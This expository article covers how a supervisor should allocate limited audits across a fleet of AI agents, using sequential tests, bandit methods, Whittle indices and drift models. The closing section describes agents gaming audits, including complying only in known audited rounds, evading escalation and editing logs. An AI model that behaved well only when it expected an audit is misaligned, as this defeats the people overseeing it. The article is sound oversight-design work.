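When audits can flag good agents, a single flag is no longer enough to identify a bad one. The supervisor has to test each agent repeatedly until the evidence is strong enough, and decide how to divide the audits among the agents still in doubt.

The standard method for one agent is the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score equal to the logarithm of the odds that the agent is bad. In our example, a flag adds ln 7 = 1.95 and a clean result subtracts ln 3 = 1.10. To keep both kinds of error at or below about 5%, the supervisor starts at zero, calls the agent bad if the score reaches +2.94 (ln 19), and clears it if the score reaches −2.94. Two flags in a row are enough to call an agent bad, and three clean results in a row to clear it.

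With these thresholds, the test misclassifies 3.4% of bad agents as good and 1.8% of good agents as bad. It needs about 4.1 audits on average for a good agent. To keep both error rates below 5%, a test with a fixed number of audits would need seven per agent, with three flags required to classify an agent as bad. If nearly all the agents in the fleet are good, the fixed test takes 140 rounds and this one takes about 81.

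Abraham Wald's 1945 work established that the sequential test needs the fewest observations on average, as Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) recall in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*. When measurements are normally distributed and error rates are very small, the best fixed-size test needs four times as many.

### The minimum number of audits

No policy can reliably clear good agents with much less work than this. The usual way to prove such a limit is to change a situation just enough that the decision should change. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) describes this method for a related problem.

 

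Imagine two fleets that are identical except that one agent is good in the first and bad in the second. The supervisor should clear this agent in the first fleet with probability at least 1 − δ, and in the second with probability at most δ. Only audits of this agent can tell the two fleets apart. When the agent is good, each audit provides on average this much evidence, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL):

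KL = f ln(f/d) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − d))

For f = 0.1 and d = 0.7, this is 0.79. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier prove that the total evidence needed is at least (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ), so the bound is:

expected audits to clear a good agent ≥ (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) / KL

With δ = 0.05, clearing an agent takes at least 2.65/0.79, or 3.3 audits on average. A fleet of 100 good agents therefore takes at least 334 audits on average, or 67 rounds. For very small δ, the bound approaches the simpler ln(1/δ)/KL. At δ = 0.05, the simpler formula gives 3.8 audits per agent and 75 rounds, which is a fair estimate but slightly too high to be a minimum.

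Raising the detection probability d from 0.7 to 0.9 more than doubles the KL, to 1.76, and lowers the minimum from 3.3 audits an agent to 1.5. A more thorough audit that achieves this is therefore worth up to about twice the time. With d at 0.7, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the minimum only from 3.3 audits an agent to 5.7. These figures assume that errors are independent from one audit to the next.

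A supervisor who trusts the starting belief may also accept fewer audits. If 5% of agents are bad, two clean results lower the probability that an agent is bad to 0.6%, which may be low enough for an agent that can do little damage. The bound applies to a supervisor who wants to miss only a small fraction of bad agents, however rare they are.

The same minimum applies if the supervisor only wants to know whether the fleet contains any bad agent. Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues (2019), in *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem*, note that finding one bad agent is enough to answer "yes", whereas answering "no" requires clearing every agent. Any of 100 good agents could cause a false "yes", so the test must limit each one's probability of doing so to δ/100. A false "no" requires the bad agent itself to pass, so the test can let that happen with probability δ. In simulations, a stopping rule based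 on this asymmetry finished with borderline cases about twice as fast as a conventional one.

### Finding bad agents before clearing the good ones

The supervisor can often find the bad agents long before being sure that none remain. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (Cohen and Zhao, 2014) studies a policy that keeps a score like the one above for every agent and audits the highest-scoring agent not yet called bad. When an agent's score passes the threshold, the supervisor can repair that agent at once and move on to the one with the next highest score.

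Cohen and Zhao compare this policy with a randomised test that Herman Chernoff proposed in 1959, using a case with three agents of which one or two are bad. Suppose agent 1 is the only bad one and already looks suspicious. Chernoff's test audits agents 2 and 3, because clearing both proves that agent 1 is bad. Auditing agent 1 directly identifies it sooner, but the supervisor must then clear the other two. With the running example's d and f and a threshold of ln 1,000, Cohen and Zhao's formulas give about 7 audits to identify agent 1 directly and about 17 with Chernoff's test. The direct policy takes about 24 audits to classify all three agents, but finding the bad agent after 7 is better if it does damage every day.

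Cohen and Zhao find that, when the permitted error is small, the time to identify the bad agents does not depend on the size of the fleet, while the time to clear the rest grows in proportion to it. This result is misleading for a fleet of 100 because it holds in the limit as the error probability approaches zero, when confirming a suspicion takes so many audits that the time spent finding a suspect hardly matters. With one bad agent, five audits a round and a threshold of ln 1,000, their formula gives 6.5 rounds, but the search takes 19 on average even without false alarms. Auditing the most suspicious agent is still sensible, but the supervisor should expect the first search through the fleet to take most of the time.

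*Active Anomaly Detection in Heterogeneous Processes* (2017) extends this approach to processes that differ from one another, as an invoicing agent and a coding agent would. Its policy performed much better than Chernoff's test in simulations.

### Learning unknown fault rates

So far we have assumed that the supervisor knows d and f. In practice, each agent may have its own unknown flag rate, and the supervisor has to learn these rates while deciding whom to audit. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

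Greedy choice, which always audits the agent with the highest flag rate so far, can permanently miss some bad agents. If five of the 100 agents are bad, an average of 1.5 of them pass when each agent is audited once. The supervisor then audits only the agents that were flagged. A flagged good agent's rate may fall from 100% towards 10% as clean results accumulate, but it never reaches zero, so it stays above the rate of any agent with no flags. Even if the supervisor removes the bad agents found this way, those that passed their first audit are never audited again.

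Starting with a cautious estimate for every agent sometimes helps. If the supervisor counts one imaginary flag and one imaginary clean result for each agent, an agent with a single clean audit has an estimated flag rate of 1/3. The estimate for a good agent with a true rate of 0.1 will eventually fall below that. The estimate for a harmless agent whose odd records draw a flag 40% of the time probably won't, so the supervisor can keep auditing that agent indefinitely and never return to a bad agent whose only audit was clean.

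Upper confidence bounds avoid this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In a common version, the score after t audits in total, n of them on this agent, is:

flag rate so far + √(2 ln t / n)

An agent's bonus shrinks with every audit and grows slowly while the supervisor ignores the agent, so no agent is neglected for good. But the bonus is large when n is small, so after 500 audits of a fleet with five bad agents, a supervisor using this formula would have audited each bad agent roughly 12 times and each good one nearly 5 times. That is only a modest improvement on round-robin after 100 rounds.

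Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a bonus. For each agent, the supervisor draws a possible flag rate at random, with rates that are likelier given the evidence drawn more often, and then audits the agent with the highest draw. For example, a good agent might be flagged in its only audit while a bad agent passes its only audit. If all flag rates were considered equally likely at the start, the bad agent has about a 17% chance of getting the higher draw. After the good agent passes nine more audits, that chance rises to 71%.

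### Why finding differs from maximising reward

Both methods come from problems in which every success is a reward, so the aim is to choose the best machine as often as possible. If each flag counted as a reward, the ideal policy would be to find one bad agent and audit it forever, but a supervisor gains little from flagging the same agent repeatedly. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier cite a proof that, with a fixed budget, any policy designed to maximise reward is poor at identifying the best option. Removing or repairing agents as soon as the evidence is strong enough reduces this problem, but the supervisor still needs a rule for when to stop.

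A supervisor usually wants to know which agents exceed an acceptable fault rate. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) compares this to an exam that any number of candidates can pass, rather than a contest for the top places. The agents closest to the threshold need the most audits. If the supervisor wants to clear agents with flag rates below 0.4, with δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 12 audits for an agent with a true rate of 0.1 and about 123 for one with a rate of 0.3. The supervisor also needs more audits when they don't know how often audits flag bad agents. Clearing 100 good agents takes at least 234 rounds with this threshold, compared with 67 when the supervisor knows that bad agents have a rate of 0.7.

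Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, study the narrower question of whether any option lies beyond a threshold, which here means whether any agent exceeds the acceptable rate. If one does, nearly all audits should go to the worst agent. If none does, every agent needs audits, and those near the threshold need more. Thompson sampling allocates audits correctly only in the first case and confidence bounds only in the second, but the supervisor does not know which case applies.

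Their solution is Murphy sampling, named after Murphy's law. It works like Thompson sampling but discards every set of draws in which no agent exceeds the threshold, so it always assumes there is a bad agent. If there is one, the audits concentrate on it. Otherwise, the most suspect agent keeps changing, which spreads the audits across agents in the right proportions. The proof concerns long runs of audits, but Murphy sampling also performed best in the paper's experiments.

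With five audits a day, a supervisor may prefer to make as few mistakes as possible by a given date rather than wait for a chosen level of certainty. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that aims to minimise the expected number of misclassified options within a fixed budget. This suits a large fleet better than minimising the chance of any mistake. It would take more than 12,000 audits to show reliably that an agent with a flag rate of 0.39 is below a threshold of 0.4, and a supervisor trying to avoid every mistake would use most of the budget on that agent. Misjudging it does little harm, and the same audits could classify hundreds of agents whose flag rates are further from the threshold.

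The supervisor can save more audits if the agents' order of risk is known. *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (2025) studies how to find the first option to reach the threshold when average results rise in a known order. If fault rates rose steadily with the number of tools an agent could use, the supervisor could concentrate audits on agents near the point where the rate becomes unacceptable. Agents well below that point would need few audits, but only as long as the assumed order was correct.

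## Scheduling audits when agents drift

If good agents can turn bad at any time, the search for bad ones never ends. Clearing 100 good agents takes about 75 rounds, and at a drift rate λ of 0.01 per round, each agent has a 53% chance of turning bad within that time. So the supervisor needs a schedule that keeps the number of bad agents low for as long as the fleet runs. For simplicity, suppose a bad agent stays bad until an audit flags it, and every flag leads to a repair that makes the agent good.

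### How belief grows between audits

In each round without an audit, the belief b that an agent is bad rises to b + (1 − b)λ. The second term is the chance that the agent was still good, 1 − b, times the chance that it turned bad in that round. After n rounds without an audit, the belief is:

1 − (1 − b)(1 − λ)^n

At λ = 0.01, the belief about a freshly repaired agent reaches 0.5 after 69 rounds.

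Drift also makes a clean audit less reassuring over time. Suppose the supervisor believes an agent has a 0.24 probability of being faulty, audits it, and finds nothing. The probability falls only to about 0.10, because the audit may have missed a fault, and drift brings it back to 0.24 after 17 rounds. A repaired agent starts at zero and takes 27 rounds to reach 0.24. If repairs are reliable, the supervisor can therefore wait ten rounds longer before re-auditing a repaired agent than one that has just passed.

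### Round-robin and random choice for identical agents

For any fleet of identical agents, the detection delay depends only on d and on T = N/B, the average number of rounds between audits of the same agent. Flagging a bad agent takes 1/d audits on average. Under round-robin, the first comes after about T/2 rounds and the rest T rounds apart, while under random choice the average wait before each audit is T. With T = 20, the mean delays are:

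round-robin: T/2 + (1/d − 1)T = T(1/d − 1/2) = 18.6 rounds

random choice: T/d = 28.6 rounds

Counting in whole rounds adds half a round to the first figure, which gives the 19 rounds used so far.

Random choice always adds T/2 rounds to the delay of a fixed rotation, however good the audits are. With perfect audits, this doubles the delay from 10 rounds to 20. With a detection probability of 0.2, it raises the delay from 90 rounds to 100, so the schedule matters much less than the quality of the audits. A supervisor who worries that agents will exploit a fixed rotation can shuffle the order within each 20-round cycle, which raises the average delay only to just under 20 rounds.

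An agent alternates between good spells, which last 1/λ rounds on average, and bad spells, which last as long as the detection delay. The share of agents that are bad at any time is therefore about:

delay / (1/λ + delay)

At λ = 0.01, about 16 of the 100 agents are bad under round-robin and 22 under random choice. These figures ignore false alarms, which do not change how many agents are bad but cause unnecessary repairs, about one every 2.6 rounds under round-robin. At λ = 0.001, only about 2 agents are bad under round-robin and 3 under random choice. At λ = 0.05, about half the fleet is bad even under round-robin.

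Better audits help only up to a point. Even if audits never missed a bad agent, the delay at λ = 0.01 would still be 10 rounds and about 9 agents would be bad. To reduce the number of bad agents to 5 with the original audits, the supervisor would need about 18 audits a round instead of 5.

Drift also changes how likely a flagged agent is to be bad. At λ = 0.01 under round-robin, an agent has a 24% chance of being bad when its turn comes, and a flag raises that to 69%, compared with 27% for an agent that starts at 5%. At λ = 0.001, a flag raises the chance to only 17%, so a supervisor who repaired every flagged agent would mostly repair good ones.

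For identical agents, round-robin is hard to improve on. The supervisor could instead always audit the agents with the highest beliefs, which means returning to repaired agents later than to those that passed. In the running example with λ = 0.01, this lowers the average number of bad agents by about a third of one agent. *From Restless to Contextual* (Xu, Nazarov and colleagues, 2025) proves that a greedy policy, which chooses the largest immediate gain, is optimal for any number of identical agents with two states. The proof assumes that the decision-maker can see every agent's current state, which a supervisor cannot do.

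### Putting a price on audits

When agents drift at different rates or do different amounts of damage, the best schedule depends on the supervisor's beliefs about all the agents together. If each of 100 agents can be in one of 20 conditions, distinguished, for example, by the number of rounds since its last audit, the fleet has 20^100 possible combinations, or about 10^130.

There is probably no fast method that finds the best audit schedule in every case. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reports that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed the exact problem to be PSPACE-hard, even if each agent's changes are completely predictable. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

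Mathematicians call this problem a restless bandit. In the ordinary bandit problem, an option changes only when someone chooses it. For that case, Gittins and Jones found that the best policy is to score each option based on its own state alone and choose the one with the highest score. This policy is not always optimal when unchosen options also change, but Peter Whittle showed in the 1980s how to construct a similar score for them.

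Whittle's method first relaxes the budget, requiring B audits per round on average instead of exactly B in every round. One round might have nine audits and the next two. Every schedule that meets the fixed budget also meets the average one, so the best relaxed schedule performs at least as well as the best one with the fixed budget. Its performance is therefore an upper bound against which to judge any fixed-budget policy.

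Next, a penalty for each audit replaces the supervisor's budget. The penalty is set so that the best choice is to make B audits a round on average. Auditing one agent then no longer leaves fewer audits for the others, so the supervisor can work out each agent's audit schedule separately. This splits the enormous scheduling problem into 100 small ones.

An agent's Whittle index is the penalty per audit at which auditing the agent now and waiting are equally good. At any lower penalty, auditing now is better. To stay within the actual budget of B audits per round, the supervisor calculates every agent's index each round and audits the B agents with the highest. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) points out that this calculation treats each agent separately, so adding an agent to the fleet doesn't change the other agents' indices.

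The index has a simple formula if audits are perfect (d = 1 and f = 0). Let h be the damage a bad agent does in a round, and b(n) the belief that an agent is bad n rounds after its last audit. Auditing it every n rounds costs, per round,

(price + h × (b(0) + b(1) + … + b(n − 1))) / n

Setting this equal to the cost of auditing every n + 1 rounds and solving for the price gives the index after n rounds:

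index = h × (n × b(n) − (b(0) + b(1) + … + b(n − 1)))

An agent with λ = 0.01 that does $100 of damage a round has an index of $185 after 20 rounds. If an audit costs less than $185 of the supervisor's time, the agent is due for one.

While the belief is low, the index is roughly hλn²/2, so it quadruples when the time since the last audit doubles. An agent that does nine times the damage of another therefore needs audits three times as often.

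For an agent left unaudited for a very long time, the index levels off at h/λ, because a repair gives 1/λ good rounds on average, each worth h. If an agent turns bad again two rounds after each repair, each audit can prevent at most two rounds of damage. Such an agent needs a redesign or tighter restrictions more than audits.

### Where greedy choice fails

A greedy supervisor audits the agents with the highest expected damage this round, h × b. This rule is simpler than the index, but it can do worse than round-robin. The table shows long-run averages, calculated from the formulas above, for two fleets of 100 agents with five perfect audits a round.

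| Fleet | Round-robin | Greedy choice | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents do $900 of damage a round when bad and 80 do $100; all drift at 0.01 | $2,330 a round | $2,440 a round | $1,730 a round |
| 90 agents drift at 0.01 and 10 at 0.5; all do the same damage | 17 bad agents | 44 bad agents | 17 bad agents |

In the first fleet, the greedy supervisor audits the high-damage agents about every 5 rounds and the others about every 63. When an agent of either kind is due for an audit, its expected damage is about $47 a round, so the greedy supervisor gives both kinds equal priority. But auditing a high-damage agent saves $47 a round only until its next audit, 5 rounds later, while the saving on a low-damage agent lasts much longer. The index policy accounts for how long the saving lasts, and audits the high-damage agents about every 9 rounds and the others about every 29.

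The second fleet has ten agents that turn bad again almost as soon as the supervisor repairs them. These ten are usually the most likely to be bad, so the greedy supervisor uses nearly all the audits on them and leaves the other 90 unaudited for about 138 rounds at a time. Round-robin avoids these long gaps and requires no calculation.

The price that balances the budget is about $370 in the first fleet, which is roughly what one more audit would save. At that price, an agent with a drift rate of 0.01 that does less than $3.70 of damage a round would never get an audit, because its index can never exceed $370.

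Greedy choice also does badly when the supervisor needs fresh information. Kuhn, Mandjes and Nazarathy (2015), in *Exploration vs Exploitation with Partially Observable Gaussian Autoregressive Arms*, study options whose quality rises and falls gradually and is visible only when they are selected. The greedy policy gets worse as future rewards count for more, because it does not account for the growing uncertainty about unselected options. Kuhn and colleagues propose using the expected value plus a multiple of the variance, which is simpler than the Whittle index and can still outperform greedy choice.

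For a supervisor who gives agents graded scores, that means adding a bonus for stale information, which should level off over time. In one of the paper's examples, the variance is 4 one round after an observation, 18.5 after ten rounds and never more than about 21. By then, nearly all the old information has gone, so further waiting adds little uncertainty.

### When the index is reliable

The method requires indexability, which means that raising the price of an audit never changes the best decision from "wait" to "audit". Without this condition, an agent could be worth auditing at $50, not worth it at $60 and worth it again at $70, and no single price would describe how urgent an audit was.

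Most proofs of indexability first show that the best policy for a single agent uses a threshold, such as "audit once the belief exceeds 0.2", and then show that the threshold rises with the price. *A near-optimal maintenance policy for automated DR devices* (2014) proves indexability for scheduling repairs to a pool of devices, and finds each index by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. *Partially observable restless bandits with restarts* (Akbarzadeh and Mahajan, 2022) proves it for machines with any number of stages of wear, provided that every service visit resets the machine and reveals its state after the reset.

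A perfect audit followed by a repair has the same effect as a reset. With d = 0.7, an agent that passes may still be bad, so these proofs no longer apply directly and the supervisor has to check indexability numerically. Such checks often find that the problem is indexable. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multirobot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,000 random versions of its robot problem at each of three discount factors, which set how much future costs count. Between 940 and 999 of each 1,000 were indexable, although the paper's quick mathematical test could confirm only 452 to 700.

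Indexability alone does not make the policy optimal. Whittle conjectured that the policy approaches the best possible average result per agent as the fleet and the budget grow in proportion and the mix of agent types stays fixed. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (Shisher, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions for this as indexability and a global attractor. A global attractor means that the fleet's mix of states settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts.

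Having more agents helps because a schedule that meets the audit budget on average will then stay proportionally closer to it each day. If each of 100 agents independently has a 5% chance of being due for an audit today, the number due has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.2, so a supervisor with five audits will often have too many or too few agents due. With 10,000 agents and 500 audits, the standard deviation is about 22, or 4% of the budget.

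The result therefore gives little information about a fleet of 100. Guarantees that hold at any fleet size are much weaker. According to Niño-Mora, *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* gives a method closely related to Whittle's that is guaranteed to achieve nearly half of the best possible reward in one class of problems. Simulations are a better guide to how much the index gains in practice.

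### Tests on robots, machines, patients and restaurants

Dahiya and colleagues simulated delivery robots that cross a city through a series of waypoints and sometimes get stuck. A few human operators can each drive or reset one robot at a time. With up to four robots and two operators, the optimal policy can be computed, and the index policy performed within 5% of it in most of the 100 cases tested. The gap widened as the number of robots per operator rose, so the 5% figure may not hold for a supervisor with 20 agents per audit.

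With up to 25 robots, computing the optimal policy was no longer practical, so Dahiya and colleagues compared four simpler ones. The index policy performed best. The second-best policy picked the robots that would benefit most from immediate help, assuming that each could also have an operator whenever it needed one later. The third was a greedy policy that looked one or two steps ahead and assumed no help after that. The worst policy helped stuck robots in random order. But the software could always detect which robots were stuck, so these results concern which robots to help rather than which to inspect.

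Akbarzadeh and Mahajan's test is closer to auditing, because nobody sees a machine's condition until a repairer visits. The repairer replaces the machine with a new one, which may itself be imperfect. With three machines and one repairer, the optimal cost was between 99.6% and 100% of the index policy's cost. In larger simulations, they measured how much the index policy saved compared with a greedy policy under four patterns of wear:

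| Machines | Saving with 1 repairer | Saving with 5 repairers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.9–11.4% | 0.8–3.7% |
| 40 | 7.2–14.6% | 1.5–8.6% |
| 60 | 6.1–14.5% | 4.1–8.4% |

Greedy choice does nearly as well as the index when there are five repairers for 20 machines. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan suggest that this is because the two policies then choose many of the same machines. The running example has 20 agents per audit, which matches the case of 20 machines and one repairer, where the index saved about 8–11%. A saving of that size is worth having, but errors in the supervisor's estimates of damage and drift could easily outweigh it.

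*Incorporating Healthcare Motivated Constraints in Restless Bandit Based Resource Allocation* (Prins, Mate and colleagues, 2020) simulates tuberculosis care with the same ratio of 1 to 20. A health worker has 500 patients and can phone 25 a day for 180 days. Each call reveals whether the patient is taking the medicine and encourages them to continue, so it works as both an audit and a repair. Round-robin achieved 55.5% of the index policy's improvement over making no calls.

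The index policy got this result by never calling 76% of the patients and calling each of the others every four or five days on average. Prins and colleagues considered this unacceptable in medicine and added a rule that every patient must be called at least once every 60 days. With this rule, the policy kept 89.4% of its improvement.

A similar minimum makes sense for AI agents. If the estimate of an agent's drift rate is too low and the index policy therefore never audits that agent, the supervisor will never discover the error. Auditing each of 100 agents at least once every 60 rounds takes 1.7 of the 5 audits per round and leaves 3.3 for the agents with the highest indices.

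City inspectors face such minimums by law or policy. Mao and Perrault (2025), in *Restless Multi-armed Bandits under Frequency and Window Constraints for Public Service Inspections*, study food inspections in Chicago, where the health department assigns each establishment a period every year and guarantees exactly one inspection within it. In their model the period is two months long. At any time an establishment would either pass or fail, but nobody knows which until it is inspected. An inspection restores it to passing.

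The ordinary index policy handles these rules poorly because it accounts only for the current month. If many inspection periods end in the same month, the inspectors may not have time for all the inspections due. Mao and Perrault therefore calculate the indices for the whole year ahead and choose the one with the highest total index from the schedules that satisfy the rules. They also optimise the inspection periods, taking care not to reveal the exact inspection date to the establishment.

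The approach improved the reward, which is based on how long establishments stay in the passing state, by up to 24% in simulations with invented data and up to 33% with real data. Much of the benefit came from moving the inspection periods. Both figures depend on a model in which inspection always fixes the problem. The results are still encouraging for a supervisor who wants to promise every agent a regular audit, because the supervisor can keep that promise while using the index.

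### Tests with AI agents

The closest studies with AI agents allocate audits to different things. *BRA-Audit* allocates audits within one joint run of several agents. It gives each output a weight equal to the number of rounds since its author's last audit, multiplied by the number of outputs it could affect, including itself. It then chooses the audits that most reduce the weight left unchecked. This resembles an index in which the damage h depends on how far an error can spread.

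On a benchmark of five coordination tasks, malicious agents reduced the average score from 0.82 to 0.44. BRA-Audit restored it to 0.82 using 54,500 tokens, the units of text a language model processes. A method that inspects agents in every round reached 0.84 with 65,800 tokens, and one that makes the agents debate reached 0.87 with 76,100. The methods differ in both how they audit and how many tokens they use, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction in tokens comes from better allocation.

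*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) compares ways to allocate a limited number of audits when estimating a quantity, but only for one agent that does not change. In theory, it is best to audit most often where the results vary most. After 20,000 episodes of the agent's work, a method that learned this allocation had a variance 7.6% above the ideal, almost the same as the 7.7% for uniform auditing. After 500,000 episodes, the learned method's excess had dropped to 1.8%. A supervisor who does 5 audits a day, or about 1,250 a year, is unlikely to collect enough data to benefit from such fine adjustments.

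*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) compares uniform audits with audits aimed at coalitions of agents, giving both the same budget at each of five levels. It allocates audits by how well they deter misconduct, which is a different problem from catching agents whose drift does not depend on the audit schedule.

### Unknown and shifting drift rates

All these policies need drift rates, and the supervisor has very little data on any one agent. Under round-robin, the supervisor audits each agent 12 or 13 times in 250 working days. In that time, an agent with λ = 0.01 gets about 3.1 flags, and one with λ = 0.02, which turns bad twice as often, gets about 4.4. This difference is far too small to tell the two agents apart.

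Groups are easier to compare. If 50 agents drift at 0.01 and another 50 at 0.02, a year of audits produces about 153 flags in the first group and 218 in the second, a clear difference. The supervisor can therefore estimate one drift rate for all the invoicing agents and another for all the coding agents. Mao and Perrault use a more elaborate version of this idea, training a single neural network on the city's inspection records to predict how likely each establishment is to move between passing and failing.

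Xu and colleagues argue that learning each agent's full pattern of change takes too long for time-limited programmes, because it requires many observations of every possible transition. They recommend learning only how much an intervention improves the next result, then choosing among the agents for which this improvement exceeds a threshold. In their simulations, this collected more reward than existing methods for learning restless bandits. However, the choice is based only on the next result, as in greedy choice, so it could undervalue audits with lasting benefits.

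Drift rates can also change, for example when a developer updates the model behind the agents. To deal with this, Shisher and colleagues estimate how agents change using only a sliding window of recent episodes, and widen the margin of error to allow for changes within the window. Shortening the window excludes more outdated behaviour but leaves fewer observations for the estimate.

The total loss from not knowing the true rates grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) V^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of episodes (not the time between audits) and V is the total change in those rates. If V is fixed, running for eight times as many episodes halves the bound on the average loss per episode. If the rates keep shifting at a constant pace, V grows along with T and the bound on the average loss never shrinks. The method learns from observed changes of state, so a supervisor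 with noisy audits would probably learn more slowly.

*MARBLE* (Amiri, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2025) proves that when an environment switches back and forth between hidden conditions, such as quiet and busy periods, a learning method can still find the right indices for the average of those conditions. The proof requires an accurate simulator of the agents, which few supervisors have. The average is also of little use after a permanent change. If an update triples the drift rate, the supervisor should discard the old estimate and audit the affected agents sooner.

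### Detecting a change from a few samples

Repairing an agent after one flag is reasonable if repairs take few resources. If they take many, the supervisor has to collect evidence that an agent has changed before repairing it, while also watching the rest of the fleet.

The cumulative sum test (CUSUM) is a common method for a single stream of results. It uses the same running score as the sequential test for agents that do not change, except that the score never falls below zero. Without this floor, a good record could long delay the detection of an agent that had turned bad. For example, an agent with 20 clean audits would have a score of about −22 and would need 12 flags to get back above zero.

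In a fleet, the supervisor also has to decide how soon to audit a flagged agent again. Suppose a repair requires two flags in a row and λ = 0.01. If the supervisor waits for the agent's next turn in the rotation, the average detection delay is about 59 rounds and 37 of the 100 agents are bad at any time. If the supervisor audits every flagged agent again in the next round, the delay falls to about 42 rounds and the number of bad agents to 29. These lower figures already account for the extra audits, which lengthen the rotation from 20 rounds to about 27.

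Both versions catch bad agents much more slowly than repairing after one flag, which leaves only 16 agents bad. But doing the second audit promptly reduces unnecessary repairs from one every 2.6 rounds to about one every 43. Which policy is better depends on how harmful it is to repair a good agent compared with leaving a bad one unrepaired for a round.

False alarms also accumulate when a supervisor watches many agents for a long time. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* notes that ordinary confidence intervals lose their stated reliability if someone recalculates them after every result. Its alternative stays valid however often the auditor looks, and it divides the permitted error equally among the agents. With 100 agents and a 5% chance of ever condemning a good one, each agent is allowed 0.05%. In the running example, the supervisor can then condemn an agent only when its results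 are at least 2,000 times as likely from a bad agent as from a good one. Reaching that threshold takes about eight audits if the agent is bad from the start. Eight audits take about 150 rounds in a 20-round rotation, but less than two weeks if the supervisor audits a suspect every day.

The guarantee holds only for agents that stay the same. When agents can change, a test that keeps checking for new faults will eventually raise a false alarm about a good agent, however strict its threshold. The supervisor can only choose how often this happens, and fewer false alarms mean a longer delay before the test detects each real fault.

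## Random audits and agents that respond to them

The schedules for drifting agents assume that an agent turns bad at the same rate whatever the supervisor does. But if an attacker, a dishonest vendor or the agent itself takes the chance of an audit into account, the audit policy also affects how many agents misbehave.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this an inspection game. The agent chooses whether to break a rule, and the supervisor chooses whether to audit. If the supervisor always audits, the agent complies and the audits are wasted. If the supervisor then stops auditing, the agent breaks the rule and auditing becomes worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides choose at random in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

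Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive this equilibrium for one AI model that answers questions and another that decides whether to check the answers. Each side's probability has to leave the other side indifferent between its two options:

audit probability = gain from a violation / loss if caught

compliance probability = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + extra cost of auditing a compliant agent)

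Suppose an agent gains 1 from a violation and loses 20 if caught. The auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses another 2 if the audited agent complied. The auditor then audits 5% of the time (1/20), and the agent complies 75% of the time (9/12).

Doubling the agent's loss to 40 halves the audit rate to 2.5% but leaves compliance at 75%. The larger loss makes violations rarer at first, so the auditor has less to find and audits less, until the agent benefits from violations again. Raising compliance requires changing the auditor's own rewards. If the reward for catching a violation increases from 10 to 20, compliance rises to 86%.

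A human supervisor may also be tempted to skip audits after months of clean results. If the supervisor instead announces an audit rate slightly above 5% and commits to it even when audits find nothing, the agent is always better off complying.

### Timetables that agents can exploit

Committing to an audit rate is different from publishing the audit dates. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a figure between 0 and 1 to a regulator in each of 12 rounds. In audited rounds, the regulator compares the reported figure with the true one and flags any gap larger than the margin of error, which is about 0.03 when the report covers 1,000 people and about 0.10 when it covers 100.

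The benchmark includes five ways of misreporting. The last column gives the average round, counting from 0, in which auditing every third round first detects each one.

| Strategy | What the firm reports | First detected |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The true figure plus 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Cherry-pick | The highest of five noisy estimates | 2.7 |
| Delay | The figure from two rounds earlier | 6.4 |
| Attrition | The true figure plus 0.05, from 100 people instead of 1,000, whenever the true figure is below 0.40 | Never |
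| OffAuditDrift | The truth in audited rounds and the true figure plus 0.05 in all others | Never |

Burnat and Davidson also test four other audit policies. One audits a single fixed round, and another audits four rounds drawn at random but published in advance. A third audits every third round and flags any report that covers fewer than 500 people. The last starts with two audits and switches to auditing every round once an observed gap exceeds 0.04.

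None of the five policies detected OffAuditDrift when the firm knew the schedule. The published random draw was no better than a regular timetable, because the firm could read the dates. The escalating policy also failed, because the firm reported honestly in both initial audits and so never triggered the others.

When the regulator kept the random draw private, it could again detect misreporting. A firm that added 0.05 in every round was caught in round 1.3 on average. A firm that guessed the schedule and reported honestly on the guessed dates was caught in round 2.1 on average. Both were caught in all 30 simulated runs, which is unsurprising because a guess of four rounds out of 12 has only a 1 in 495 chance of matching all four audits.

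These results are about detection, not deterrence, because the benchmark has no gains or penalties and the simulated firm keeps misreporting after it is caught. The benchmark also covers only one firm, with invented data, so it does not show how often real firms or AI agents exploit an audit schedule.

For a fleet, the supervisor can publish the audit rate but should keep secret which agents will be audited. Shuffling a 20-round rotation only partly achieves this, because an agent that knows it has just been audited is safe until the cycle ends, 9.5 rounds later on average. Drawing five agents afresh each round removes the safe period but delays detection by about ten rounds compared with a fixed rotation. Reading logs without notifying the agent also helps, because the agent then cannot tell when a safe period has begun.

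Another solution is to keep the rotation but sample work from the whole period since the last audit. If the supervisor spreads the same amount of reading over 20 days of work, a violation on any one day has at least a 3.5% chance of being found (0.7/20). Random daily audits also give a 3.5% chance (0.05 × 0.7). Sampling the whole period works only if the agent cannot edit its log, and the supervisor may not find the violation until 20 days later.

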